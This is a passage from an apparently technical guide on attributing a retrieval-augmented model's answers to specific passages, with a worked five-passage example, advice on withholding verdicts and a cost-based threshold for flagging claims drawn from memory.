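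The checklist covers many kinds of model, so it leaves out some details that matter for retrieved passages. A report should also give the order of the passages and the question, the answer's probability with no passages, the known copies of the fact, and whether the researcher removed them together. It should include the rankings that the researcher rejected, along with the test that counted against each. A report on the five-passage case could be short:

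The value in the answer depended on having passage 1 or passage 4. The answer's probability was 0.92 with all the passages, at least 0.90 with either of these two removed, and 0.12 with both removed. With only one of the two as context, it was at least 0.86. These tests do not show which of the two the model used. Passage 3 ranked first by attention, but editing its value did not change the answer. Passage 5 ranked first by gradients, but removing it had little effect. The remaining tests are a run with no passages and an edit to passage 5.

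### When to withhold a verdict

A researcher should withhold only the part of the verdict that the evidence doesn't support. In the five-passage case, that means naming passages 1 and 4 but not choosing between them. Withholding more can mean rejecting correct answers. The EVICT system, for example, masks the region a model cites and declines to answer if the answer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues estimate that if Qwen2.5-VL always cited the region annotators had marked, this rule would reject 86% of its correct answers when the fact was duplicated, compared with 16% when it wasn't.

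No single passage should be credited with the answer if removing random passages of the same length has a similar effect, or if the gap between the top scores is smaller than the method's usual variation between runs. If removing a passage has a large effect but editing the value in it has none, the passage matters, but the reason is unclear. Some edits give no usable result. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19% to 24% of their records because the new answer contained neither the original value nor the false one. Even when a model follows an edited passage, its original answer may have come from memory.

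How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Abbas and colleagues derive a threshold for flagging claims that came from memory. If missing such a claim is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + c). The same rule can apply to naming a passage. Someone choosing passages to check by hand may consider a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, so being right 17% of the time is enough. For someone about to accuse a publisher of planting false text, a false accusation might be ten times as bad as a miss, so they would need to be right more than 91% of the time.
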